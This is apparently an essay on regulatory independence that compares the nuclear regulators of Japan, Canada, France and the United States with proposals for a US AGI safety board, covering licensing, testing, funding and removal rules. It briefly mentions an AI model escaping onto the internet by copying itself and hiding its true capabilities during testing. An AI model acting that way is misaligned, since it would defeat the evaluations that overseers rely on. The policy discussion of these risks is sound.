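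In July 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that TEPCO and NISA, the nuclear regulator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity, but NISA never made TEPCO fix this. The utilities had also lobbied for years against stricter rules. NISA had failed to pass on emergency measures that the NRC ordered at American plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

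This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything in the NRC's record, because the leniency lasted for years and the industry had worked to get it. NISA also knew about the danger, so it failed more from a lack of will than a lack of knowledge. Independence ought to correct that kind of failure, but the inquiry blamed the habits of a whole system of officials and companies, which a new statute could not change quickly.

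### The new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. One purpose of its founding Act is to end the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear power (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The NRA comes under the environment ministry instead of the industry ministry, and its chair and four commissioners must "exercise their authority independently". The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament, and nobody who works for a nuclear company can serve.

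Commissioners of Japan's NRA have stronger protection from dismissal than the NRC's ever had. A criminal sentence or a job in the industry disqualifies a commissioner automatically. Otherwise, the prime minister can dismiss one only for incapacity, a breach of duty or unbecoming conduct, and must first hear the NRA's opinion and get the consent of both houses of the Diet. An American president never needed Congress's consent to remove a commissioner for cause. The Japanese rule also protects the chair's position, which the American rule never did.

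Japan's reform changed the law much more than the staff. The American Nuclear Society's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency* reported that most of the NRA's staff, some 400 to 500 people, came from NISA. A change of staff therefore can't be the main reason for any difference in how the new agency behaved.

### Fifteen restarts and one refusal

The accident led to the shutdown of all 54 of Japan's reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Their owners have since closed 21 for good, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi. Before any of the other 33 can restart, it must meet standards that the NRA introduced in July 2013. JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a list by the country's nuclear industry association, shows that owners had applied to restart 25 reactors by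 7 August 2026. The NRA had approved 18 and refused one, and 15 were back in commercial operation.

The median wait for an approval was about three and a half years, but some owners waited far longer:

| Reactor | Applied | NRA's decision | Back in commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai-1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | September 2015 |
| Takahama-1 | March 2015 | Approved April 2016 | August 2023 |
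| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa-6 | September 2013 | Approved December 2017 | April 2026 |
| Shimane-2 | December 2013 | Approved September 2021 | January 2025 |
| Tomari-3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| Tsuruga-2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | None |

The NRA is responsible for only part of these delays. Owners had to finish their safety work and, by custom, get the consent of local governments, which JAIF notes is not required by law. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the NRA spent more than two years barring TEPCO from loading fuel because of security failures, and the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until late 2025.

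The owner of Tsuruga-2 could not rule out that a fault under the reactor building might become active. S&P Global (2024) reported that the review had already been suspended for two years because of problems with the company's documents. The company had to show that the fault was not dangerous, so the NRA did not have to prove that it was. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would shut down a running reactor.

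In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, the political scientist Florentine Koppenborg gives the NRA's independence much of the credit for this strictness and argues that the agency resisted capture and raised the utilities' costs. Only six reactors were running in 2020 (Koppenborg 2021, *Nuclear Restart Politics*). The government did not cause this delay, since the party that took office in 2012 wanted quick restarts. A regulator inside the industry ministry would probably have given way sooner.

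Factors other than independence may explain why the NRA was stricter. Every Japanese reactor was already shut, so the NRA could be strict simply by withholding approval to restart, whereas the NRC's weaker response to Fukushima concerned plants that were still running. Many Japanese people also distrusted nuclear power after the accident, which made it politically risky for politicians to pressure the regulator. Independence may even have helped the industry, because local governments were unlikely to accept restarts that NISA had approved.

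The NRA has since made some concessions. In February 2023 it voted four to one to revise its rules in time for a government bill that would let reactors run for longer. JAIF reported that the dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, repeated his objections. He stayed on the commission until his term ended in 2024. In 2019 the NRA had decided to shut any restarted reactor whose owner missed the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the NRA extended those deadlines in August 2026, averting at least one shutdown. Both changes may have been reasonable, but they were what a pro-nuclear government wanted.

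Governments can also change the NRA by choosing its members. In 2014 the cabinet replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, who led the NRA's earthquake reviews, when his term as commissioner ended, according to World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator*. As with Jeff Baran at the NRC, protection from dismissal didn't guarantee him another term.

### False data at Hamaoka

Independence did not stop a utility from deceiving the NRA. Chubu Electric applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, which sits above a major earthquake zone. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant could face, and it told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic data at random and used one close to the average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company had actually asked a contractor to pick favourable results from more than 1,000 sets, and in some cases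 from nearly 30,000.

The NRA broadly accepted the estimate in 2023. It learned of the fraud only in February 2025, from a whistleblower, according to Newsday. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the NRA secretariat found the company had continued the fraud even after the investigation began. In September 2026 Chubu withdrew both applications and announced that its president and its chair would resign (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026)).

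A captured regulator might have suppressed the whistleblower's report, so independence probably helped at that stage. But it had not helped the NRA detect the fraud during nearly ten years of review. To detect it, the agency would have needed the company's raw data, or the staff and computers to redo the calculation. An AGI safety board would be just as easy to fool if it let developers choose which test results to submit.

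### Chalk River and Linda Keen

In Canada, the regulator itself came under attack. The NRU reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made radioactive isotopes that hospitals around the world used for diagnosis and treatment. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a federally owned company, ran it under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The licence required two cooling pumps to have an emergency power supply that would survive an earthquake. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, it emerged that AECL had never connected the pumps to that supply.

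AECL then kept changing its plans, as the Federal Court of Canada's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) recounts. On 27 November it proposed restarting with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a licence change, a hearing and evidence that the reactor would be safe. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. The next day Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, asked for an immediate hearing to approve the restart. Linda Keen, the commission's president, said she would expedite the hearing once AECL applied. AECL promised its documents by 13 December.

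On 10 December 2007 the cabinet drew up a directive telling the commission to take account of patients who depended on isotopes. Keen, the commission's president, received it at 11 the next morning. That afternoon, ministers introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days regardless of the licence conditions on the pumps, and it became law on 12 December with support from all parties. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet removed Keen as president but left her on the commission as an ordinary member.

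The government argued that the shutdown had seriously threatened people's health and that Keen had failed to use the means she had to end it. Lunn wrote that the commission had not changed its approach even after the directive, which cast doubt on Keen's judgment. The government's argument is a serious one, because a patient who misses a cancer scan can die of the delay, and a regulator that considers only the reactor ignores that risk.

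Keen replied that Lunn had not accused her of personal misconduct and was objecting instead to the commission's actions. She said that public comments by Lunn and the prime minister, Stephen Harper, made a fair hearing by the cabinet impossible. She asked for an independent review but did not get one.

Keen's defence of her conduct was stronger than the government's case against her. She had the directive for only a few hours before the bill appeared, and AECL had still not sent the evidence that a hearing needed. Lunn, who was judging the dispute between the regulator and AECL, was also the minister responsible for AECL. The government had a better case for the bill itself. Parliament weighed the patients' needs against the earthquake risk, took responsibility in public and limited the exception to 120 days. The bill solved the shortage, and removing Keen a month later did nothing more for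 patients.

Keen went to court, but in April 2009 Justice Roger Hughes ruled against her. He found that commissioners served "during good behaviour", so the government needed cause to remove them, but that the president held that post "at pleasure". The statute did not specify the president's tenure, and an earlier case had settled how to interpret that omission. The law required only that Keen receive notice and a chance to respond, and Lunn had given her both. Chase (2009), in *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules*, summed up the ruling as giving the government the right to fire her without proving misconduct.

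Hughes also wrote that, if the stricter standard had covered the presidency, the government's grounds would have been inadequate, Keen's letter would have answered any suggestion of bad behaviour, and the process would have shown "a clear lack of fairness". The outcome therefore depended on the wording of a job title. Before 2025, the NRC's chair and commissioners had much the same unequal protection from removal.

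The reactor ran safely through its 120 days. In May 2009 a heavy-water leak closed it again for more than a year, causing another isotope shortage. The leak was unrelated to the pumps, so it doesn't vindicate Keen, but it shows how much the world's hospitals relied on one old reactor.

### France's merger

France's state-owned utility, EDF, runs all the country's power reactors, but since 2006 the regulator has been an independent authority outside the ministries. In 2017 it used that independence to order EDF to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin until the company had strengthened a canal embankment that a severe earthquake might breach.

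Until 2025 France also had one body, the technical institute IRSN, assess safety evidence and another, the safety authority ASN, make the decisions. In early 2023 the government announced that it would break up IRSN. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the aim was to "strengthen synergies" while France expanded its nuclear programme. Parliament rejected the plan that spring, but the government proposed another, and a law of May 2024 merged the two bodies. The new authority, which has five commissioners, opened on 1 January 2025 (ASNR (2025)).

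A speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing said the law's main purpose was to prevent accidents, while ASNR's *On 1st January 2025, the ASN and IRSN became the French Authority* says it was meant "to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry". The merger combined about 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 ASN officials, according to figures given at the hearing.

The experts arguably gained independence from the government, because ministers supervised IRSN but don't supervise the new authority. But they lost some independence from the people they advise. When IRSN disagreed with ASN, the public could compare two institutions' positions, whereas an expert who disagrees now is contradicting an employer. Parliament saw the problem and required the authority to adopt internal rules on the boundary between assessment and decision, which it did in January 2025, according to ASNR's *ASN Annual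 report 2024*. These rules are easier to change than a statute, and it is too early to know whether the experts have become more careful about what they write.

The merger makes France's regulator more like the NRC, whose technical staff have always worked for the commission they advise. However, the NRC also has the ACRS as an outside check.

### Few countries and fewer accidents

None of these cases shows directly that independence prevents accidents. Suppose a country's reactors have one severe accident in every 5,000 years of operation, and a more independent regulator would halve that rate. If the country ran 15 reactors for 20 years, or 300 reactor-years, the chance of a severe accident would be about 6 percent under the less independent regulator and 3 percent under the more independent one. The country would most likely have no accident under either. Japan had no meltdown at a power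 reactor under NISA before 2011, so anyone judging NISA by that record in 2010 would have rated it well.

Researchers therefore have to judge regulators by what they do, such as refusing a licence or closing a plant. These measures are imperfect, since a refusal may be a mistake. The countries also differ in ways that affect the results. Japan's utilities are mostly private companies, AECL belonged to the Canadian government and EDF belongs to the French state. A government that owns a reactor loses money when its regulator closes it, even if the law makes the regulator independent. Japan's regulator, its safety standards and much of its public opinion changed at almost the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new law.

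There are also few highly independent nuclear regulators to study. The conference paper *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* notes that nuclear safety agencies tend to be less independent and less powerful than regulators in other industries, and treats the NRA as an unexpected exception.

The evidence is strongest for separating regulators from promoters. NISA and the AEC worked under different political systems, yet both played down dangers that their own experts had identified or that were recorded in their own files. Canada's case suggests that the separation should extend to ministers, since Lunn oversaw both the regulator and the reactor's operator in the Chalk River dispute.

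The effect of protection from dismissal is harder to judge. Keen's lawyers argued that the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires regulators to be separate from promoters of nuclear power, also supported secure tenure for the commission's president. Hughes replied that they had not shown him any part that dealt with tenure. Japan has the strongest protection of the countries compared here, and its regulator frustrated a pro-nuclear government for more than a decade without losing a commissioner mid-term. But no prime minister has tried to dismiss one. The protection may have deterred them, or they may have thought the public would not forgive a dismissal.

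## Proposals for an NRC for AI and how far the comparison holds

The best-known discussion of an NRC for AI took place on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee about six months after the company released ChatGPT. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record, shows that Senator Lindsey Graham brought up the NRC. Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because the commission has to license it, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a licence away.

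Altman then proposed a new agency that would license AI work above some level of capability. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results. He said the scheme was meant for models approaching AGI and that the models of 2023 didn't need it. When Senator Peter Welch compared a licence for an AI system with one for a reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

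The other witnesses were less keen on the nuclear comparison. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted an agency but preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. The NRC, by contrast, can't accept less than adequate protection in exchange for benefits. Christina Montgomery of IBM first said that no new agency was needed because existing regulators could police particular uses of AI, though she softened this position under questioning.

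Microsoft went further than OpenAI in proposing to license both the most capable models and the data centres that test and run them. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* quotes the 2023 plan.

That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a law, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. An "independent oversight body" would license companies that made advanced general-purpose models or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. These companies would have to test models before release and report serious incidents. The body would have strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture. The framework didn't set a passing result for any test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define the key terms before anyone could license AI companies.

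### From licensing to testing

By May 2025 Altman had changed his emphasis. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that he and other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. The hearing was about competition with China, which Altman had already listed in 2023 among the dangers of a badly designed agency.

Hawley and Blumenthal also retreated from licensing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Senate that September, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the largest systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

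But the bill bans release only for developers who refuse to cooperate. A company could take part, get alarming results and release the system anyway. The programme's main purpose is to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also prepare options for handling superintelligence, including nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

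In June 2026 the two leading American developers published rival plans. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to aviation rather than nuclear power. He wrote that AI models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that regulators should block or reverse the release of those that fail.

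| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would cover | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | New agency | Models above a capability threshold | Licence, which the agency could revoke |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Advanced general-purpose models and risky uses | Licence, on conditions |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Ban for developers who don't take part |
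| OpenAI, 2026 | CAISI | The most capable models | None |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Federal government, using independent tests | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by large companies | Could block or delay |

The last two rows draw on Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Quartz (2026). OpenAI's plan is much weaker than what Altman proposed in 2023. Anthropic's is stronger than anything Washington was seriously considering, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say the company wanted strict rules to protect its own lead. Marcus raised the same worry in 2023 about rules that only big companies could afford to follow. Anthropic's plan partly addresses this worry by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

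Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a board of technical experts that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. He compared it to Finra, which regulates stockbrokers under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering a similar body, but that it was unclear how the body would be funded and what tests it would run.

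In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have written CAISI into law and overridden state AI rules for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it in committee.

### The White House Accord

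No federal law requires a licence for an AI model. The Trump administration aims to promote innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and has instead made two voluntary arrangements with companies.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the order does not require a licence or advance clearance. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but kept it confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked President Trump to publish it.

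The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this voluntary review amounts to licensing in practice. If so, it lacks most of what makes NRC licensing accountable. Someone who objects to a reactor can read the standard, request a hearing and, if admitted to it, go to court. A confidential review offers outsiders none of this, and a company that feels pressured to delay a model may have no formal decision to appeal.

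The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

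The White House task force that runs the Accord agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also gives a January date for board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the Accord has no penalties for missing a date.

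These are the tools of financial regulation, and they can be useful because an outside auditor may find problems that managers prefer not to see. But in finance, the law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a separate board inspects the auditors. The Accord's auditors will start work before the standards for internal controls are due, so at first they may have little to audit against.

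The closest nuclear equivalent is INPO, the industry's own inspection body, which probably worked partly because companies also feared the NRC. AI companies have no such regulator to fear, although the threat of a law like the FRONTIER Act might have a similar effect for a while.

### The NRC as a model and as a warning

People who cite the NRC as a model usually argue that regulators tend to err on the safe side. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes their view that regulation usually prevents bad things but also good ones. The post says the United States has had no major nuclear accident since the NRC opened in 1975, which overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. If an AGI disaster could be permanent, an agency that blocks too much might still be worth having, because people can build a delayed system later.

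The NRC's record supports only half of this argument, because the agency was often lenient with reactors that were already running. Delay protects people only if developers elsewhere can't release an equally dangerous system first.

Critics say so much caution does too much harm. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the NRC regulated nuclear power "to near death" and that more people died of pollution as a result. This is the most serious objection to copying the NRC, but the article exaggerates the agency's part in nuclear power's decline, which also had economic causes.

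The Spectator Australia draws a narrower lesson from the AEC and the NRC, warning against a single agency for all AI. It thinks the United States made the opposite mistake with the early internet. The warning applies well to the 2023 framework, which would have put facial recognition and general-purpose models under one body. It applies less to the later proposals, which cover only the largest models and leave other uses of AI to existing regulators.

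### Dose and capability

An NRC inspector can measure radiation with a meter, and a millisievert means the same thing at every plant. People can agree on the size of a dose even when they disagree about the effects of very small ones. AI has no comparable unit. Altman suggested regulating models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, and a regulator would need a separate test for each danger. Khan writes that the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on don't yet exist. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) similarly concedes that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI is "young".

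A capability test can also miss a capability that the model has. If a model fails to design a pathogen, it may be unable to, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Uranium emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system could hide its true capabilities during a test. The 2025 bill includes such hiding in its definition of "scheming behavior."

Lawmakers have therefore used computing power as a substitute, because it is easy to count. In 2023 Altman called it the easiest threshold but preferred one based on capability, partly because better algorithms would make any fixed number out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a system that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a sixteenth as many after four years, or about 6 × 10²⁴. That is below the thresholds in the 2025 bill and Anthropic's plan, yet the system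 would be just as dangerous. Under the bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution that became law.

### Concrete and software

A reactor is a large building that takes years to construct and needs fuel that few companies can make. The NRC knows where all 94 power reactors are and can order one to shut down. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can copy once the developer publishes the weights, and withdrawing the licence won't remove the copies. The 2025 bill therefore treats publication as a form of release. Its controls would have to work the first time, since the government couldn't correct a mistake by ordering a shutdown.

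The comparison holds better before a model is released. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Altman told senators that this supply chain gave the United States a way to set international standards. Microsoft's idea of licensing data centres also relies on the need for so many chips, and a data centre is much more like a reactor than a model is. But if training becomes cheaper, a regulator that controls only the chips will gradually lose control over training.

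A national regulator's lack of authority abroad also matters more for AI. A badly run reactor in another country is unlikely to hurt anyone in Ohio, but people in Ohio can use a foreign model or be harmed by one. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin worried that even a great American agency could do nothing about AI from abroad.

### Operating history and the safety standard

American reactors have run for decades, and the NRC has records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI developers replace their models within months, and a fault in one model may be weak evidence about the next.

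Even so, the NRC has never had enough experience to measure the risk of the worst accidents directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a severe accident happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, it would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one, which would take the country's 94 reactors almost 320 years. The agency instead calculates the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI developer could run 30,000 tests quickly and cheaply, but the result would cover only the situations tested, and nobody can calculate a model's overall risk from its parts as engineers do for a reactor.

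Congress never defined "adequate protection" in nuclear law, but since 1954 regulators have turned it into dose limits, design rules and numerical estimates of risk. AI so far has only similarly vague legal language, without the detailed rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This sets a numerical threshold for harm, but for likelihood the bill requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The bill also refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so somebody would have to decide what is acceptable. An AGI board would have to develop its safety standard while already regulating the technology, as the AEC did in the 1950s.

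### Eighteen months and seven weeks

President Trump gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which is fast for the NRC. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate, roughly one model every 12 days, the company would release about 45 models during a single 18-month review.

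Even the one-month review in Trump's June order would be hard to fit in, because two or three of the company's models would be under review at any time. Legislation is even slower. The FRONTIER Act went from draft to bill in seven weeks, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, called astounding, but it has not yet become law.

The count of models overstates the problem somewhat. Several of those releases belong to one family, and the NRC doesn't repeat its whole review each time a plant changes its fuel. But NRC staff can usually tell from the engineering whether a change to a reactor is minor, whereas a small amount of extra training can give a model an ability its predecessor lacked, and a regulator may learn this only by testing the new version.

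### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Governing AGI would also be harder because most of the experts work for the companies. Atomic energy began as a government monopoly, so in 1946 the people who understood it already worked for the government or its contractors. Even so, congressional staff doubted in the 1950s that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough of them. An AI regulator would have to hire from the companies it regulates. Blumenthal warned at the 2023 hearing that a new agency without scientific expertise would fail because the companies "will run circles around them". When Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run such an agency, Altman offered to send him names.

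Hassabis's plan would ease the shortage by having the industry pay for the experts and their computers, but it would also make the regulator depend on the industry for its budget. The fraud at Hamaoka, which Japan's regulator failed to detect, shows why an agency must be able to check companies' submissions itself.

The state also has a stronger interest in AI than it had in civilian reactors. A nuclear power station does little for the armed forces, but a model that finds software flaws can help defend or attack a network. The June order put the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, in charge of evaluating models. The advocates who wrote to Trump in September objected that the confidential process gives the government "priority access" to new systems. A reviewer that also wants to use a model has a reason to approve it, or to keep it from everyone else. Separating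 regulators from promoters, as Congress did in 1974, would be difficult when the main promoters include the military and intelligence agencies.

Demand for AI has already affected the NRC. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that governments have reduced nuclear regulators' independence to get electricity for data centres, citing a supposed AI arms race. The institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that Trump told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments on radiation limits, although both have reasons to want AI quickly. If competition over AI can weaken the rules for reactors, a board that regulated AI directly would face much more pressure.

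Control over AGI could also make the regulator itself powerful. An NRC commissioner can misuse a licensing vote to help or hurt a utility, but a board with early access to AGI might be able to use it to outwit rivals or influence an election. The 2025 bill would let the energy secretary demand the weights of every leading model. One department could then hold copies of them all, which an official could misuse or a spy could steal. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the members of such a board and appoint people who would use its access as the president wished.

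Leaving AGI unregulated would not remove this danger, because the power would stay with the few companies able to build it. Voters have no say in who runs OpenAI or Google, whereas they can remove a president. Marcus told the senators in 2023 that he feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a handful of companies shaped what people believed.

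## Design choices for an AGI safety board

A public board could take some of that power away from the companies, but someone would then have to control the board. No single rule determined who controlled the NRC, because its mission, budget and hearings all affected who could influence it. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* makes the general point that protection from dismissal is only one dimension of a regulator's independence. Congress could copy some parts of the NRC for an AGI board and change others.

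Most of the options in the table are inferences from the NRC's record. The last column shows where an option has another origin.

| Part | Option for an AGI board | Evidence from the NRC | Cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Safety only | The AEC played down dangers while it promoted reactors | Nobody on the board has to count the benefits of a delayed system | Inference |
| Leadership | Five members decide policy, and the chair acts alone only in emergencies | Jaczko stopped the Yucca Mountain review by treating it as a budget matter | Slower decisions | Carter's 1980 plan |
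| Removal | Let the president dismiss members, but stop a depleted board from acting | Trump fired Hanson despite the removal clause | Paralysis | Congressional Research Service |
| Funding | A fixed levy on large developers, set for several years | Senators threatened more than 700 NRC jobs in 1998 | Congress has less hold over a bad board | Inference |
| Safety rule | Congress sets the acceptable risk and the board designs the tests | Congress never defined "adequate protection" | Nobody can yet measure the risk | Inference |
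| Expert review | An outside committee that chooses its own subjects | The ACRS raised doubts about the Lake Erie reactor | A second review takes time | The ACRS before 2026 |
| Public challenge | Hearings for challengers named in the statute | The NRC decides whom to admit, and so who can sue | Delay, and a risk of leaks | Inference |
| Review by elected officials | Congress can overrule the board by law, and the board publishes White House contacts | Congress revoked an NRC radiation policy in 1992 | Overruling the board is slow | Inference |

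### Benefits, budgets and acceptable risk

A board that considered only safety would avoid the AEC's conflict of interest, but it might ignore the patients whom a delayed AI system could have helped. Congress could weigh those benefits itself, as Canada's parliament did over the Chalk River reactor, and the public would know that Congress had accepted the risk. Trump has instead ordered the NRC to weigh economic and security benefits in its licensing decisions, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the NRC approved a reactor because it was safe or because the White House wanted it.

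An AGI safety board should avoid two features of the NRC's funding. Yearly budgets let senators threaten to cut the agency's staff, and hourly fees make applicants pay for every question a reviewer asks. A levy on AI companies that Congress fixed for five years at a time would weaken both pressures. The levy shouldn't rise with the companies' revenue, because the board would then gain from the industry's growth.

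Mukunda (2026), who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that AI companies should want a "strong, expert, insulated regulator", because the public distrusts AI too much to accept it without one. Mukunda wants the industry to use its money and influence to support the government's expertise. That makes sense for the industry as a whole, but a company waiting for approval of its most important product may gain more from a weak regulator. The industry's money would therefore have to come from a compulsory levy.

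Congress could also decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting a system's chance of causing a catastrophe to one in a million per year. Elected officials would then make the value judgment that they left to the NRC. But there is no way to measure that chance, so the limit would look more precise than the evidence justifies. For now, Congress might do better to list the dangerous abilities that require approval and set a date for reviewing each precaution the board adopts.

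### Members, experts and challengers

A board of five members with equal votes limits the damage from one bad appointment, but only if the members vote. Two NRC commissioners declined to vote on continuing the Yucca Mountain review, and commissioners later took months to act on staff proposals. An AGI board could give its members 30 days to vote and treat silence as agreement with the staff's recommendation. This would give the staff more power, and some members might vote before they understood the question.

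An outside expert committee would need a statutory right to choose its own subjects and publish its findings, so that the board couldn't take that freedom away as the NRC is doing with the ACRS.

Congress would also have to say who could challenge an approval. If the board made that decision itself, a rule like the one in *NRC v. Texas* would also let it control who could sue it. Congress could instead give state attorneys general and a few independent research groups the right to challenge approvals, and let them see test results under secrecy rules. Some of them would probably use that right mainly to delay products they disliked, as opponents did at Shoreham.

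### What Congress can still do after *Slaughter*

Congress probably can no longer protect the members of a licensing board from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service listed its remaining options three days after the ruling. The list covers agencies in general, so the AGI examples here are inferences:

- Congress can delegate less. It can take powers away from an agency, divide them among several agencies or abolish it. An AGI statute could let the board license systems above a threshold without letting it move the threshold.
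- The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require its consent for some lower-ranking officials too, such as the board's head of testing.
- Congress can require procedures before an agency acts, such as public notice and a chance to comment. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of this kind.
- It can set a quorum, so that an agency can't act with too few members.
- It can require a supermajority. If the president's party holds three of five seats, a four-vote rule gives the other party a say.

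These tools limit what the remaining members can do after a president fires someone, but none of them prevents the firing. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

Congress would also need to write the limits early. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that Congress can grant a power by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it will veto a bill to take it back. Reclaiming the power may then require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress could write the limits into the statute that creates the AGI board, while the president still needs its votes.

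### Four votes out of five

Suppose the law creates a five-member board, allows at most three members from one party and requires four votes for any decision. If the president dismisses the two members from the other party and nominates nobody to replace them, the three remaining members cannot make any decisions.

A president might fire the two members from the other party on a five-seat board that needs a four-fifths vote to act. If the law requires four-fifths of all five seats, the board still needs four votes, so the three remaining members can't decide anything even if they all agree. If the law instead requires four-fifths of the sitting members, the board needs 2.4 votes, which means three in practice. The president's three allies can then do anything the full board could do, without the other party's consent. If the president fired two more members, the last one could act alone,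 since four-fifths of one rounds up to one.

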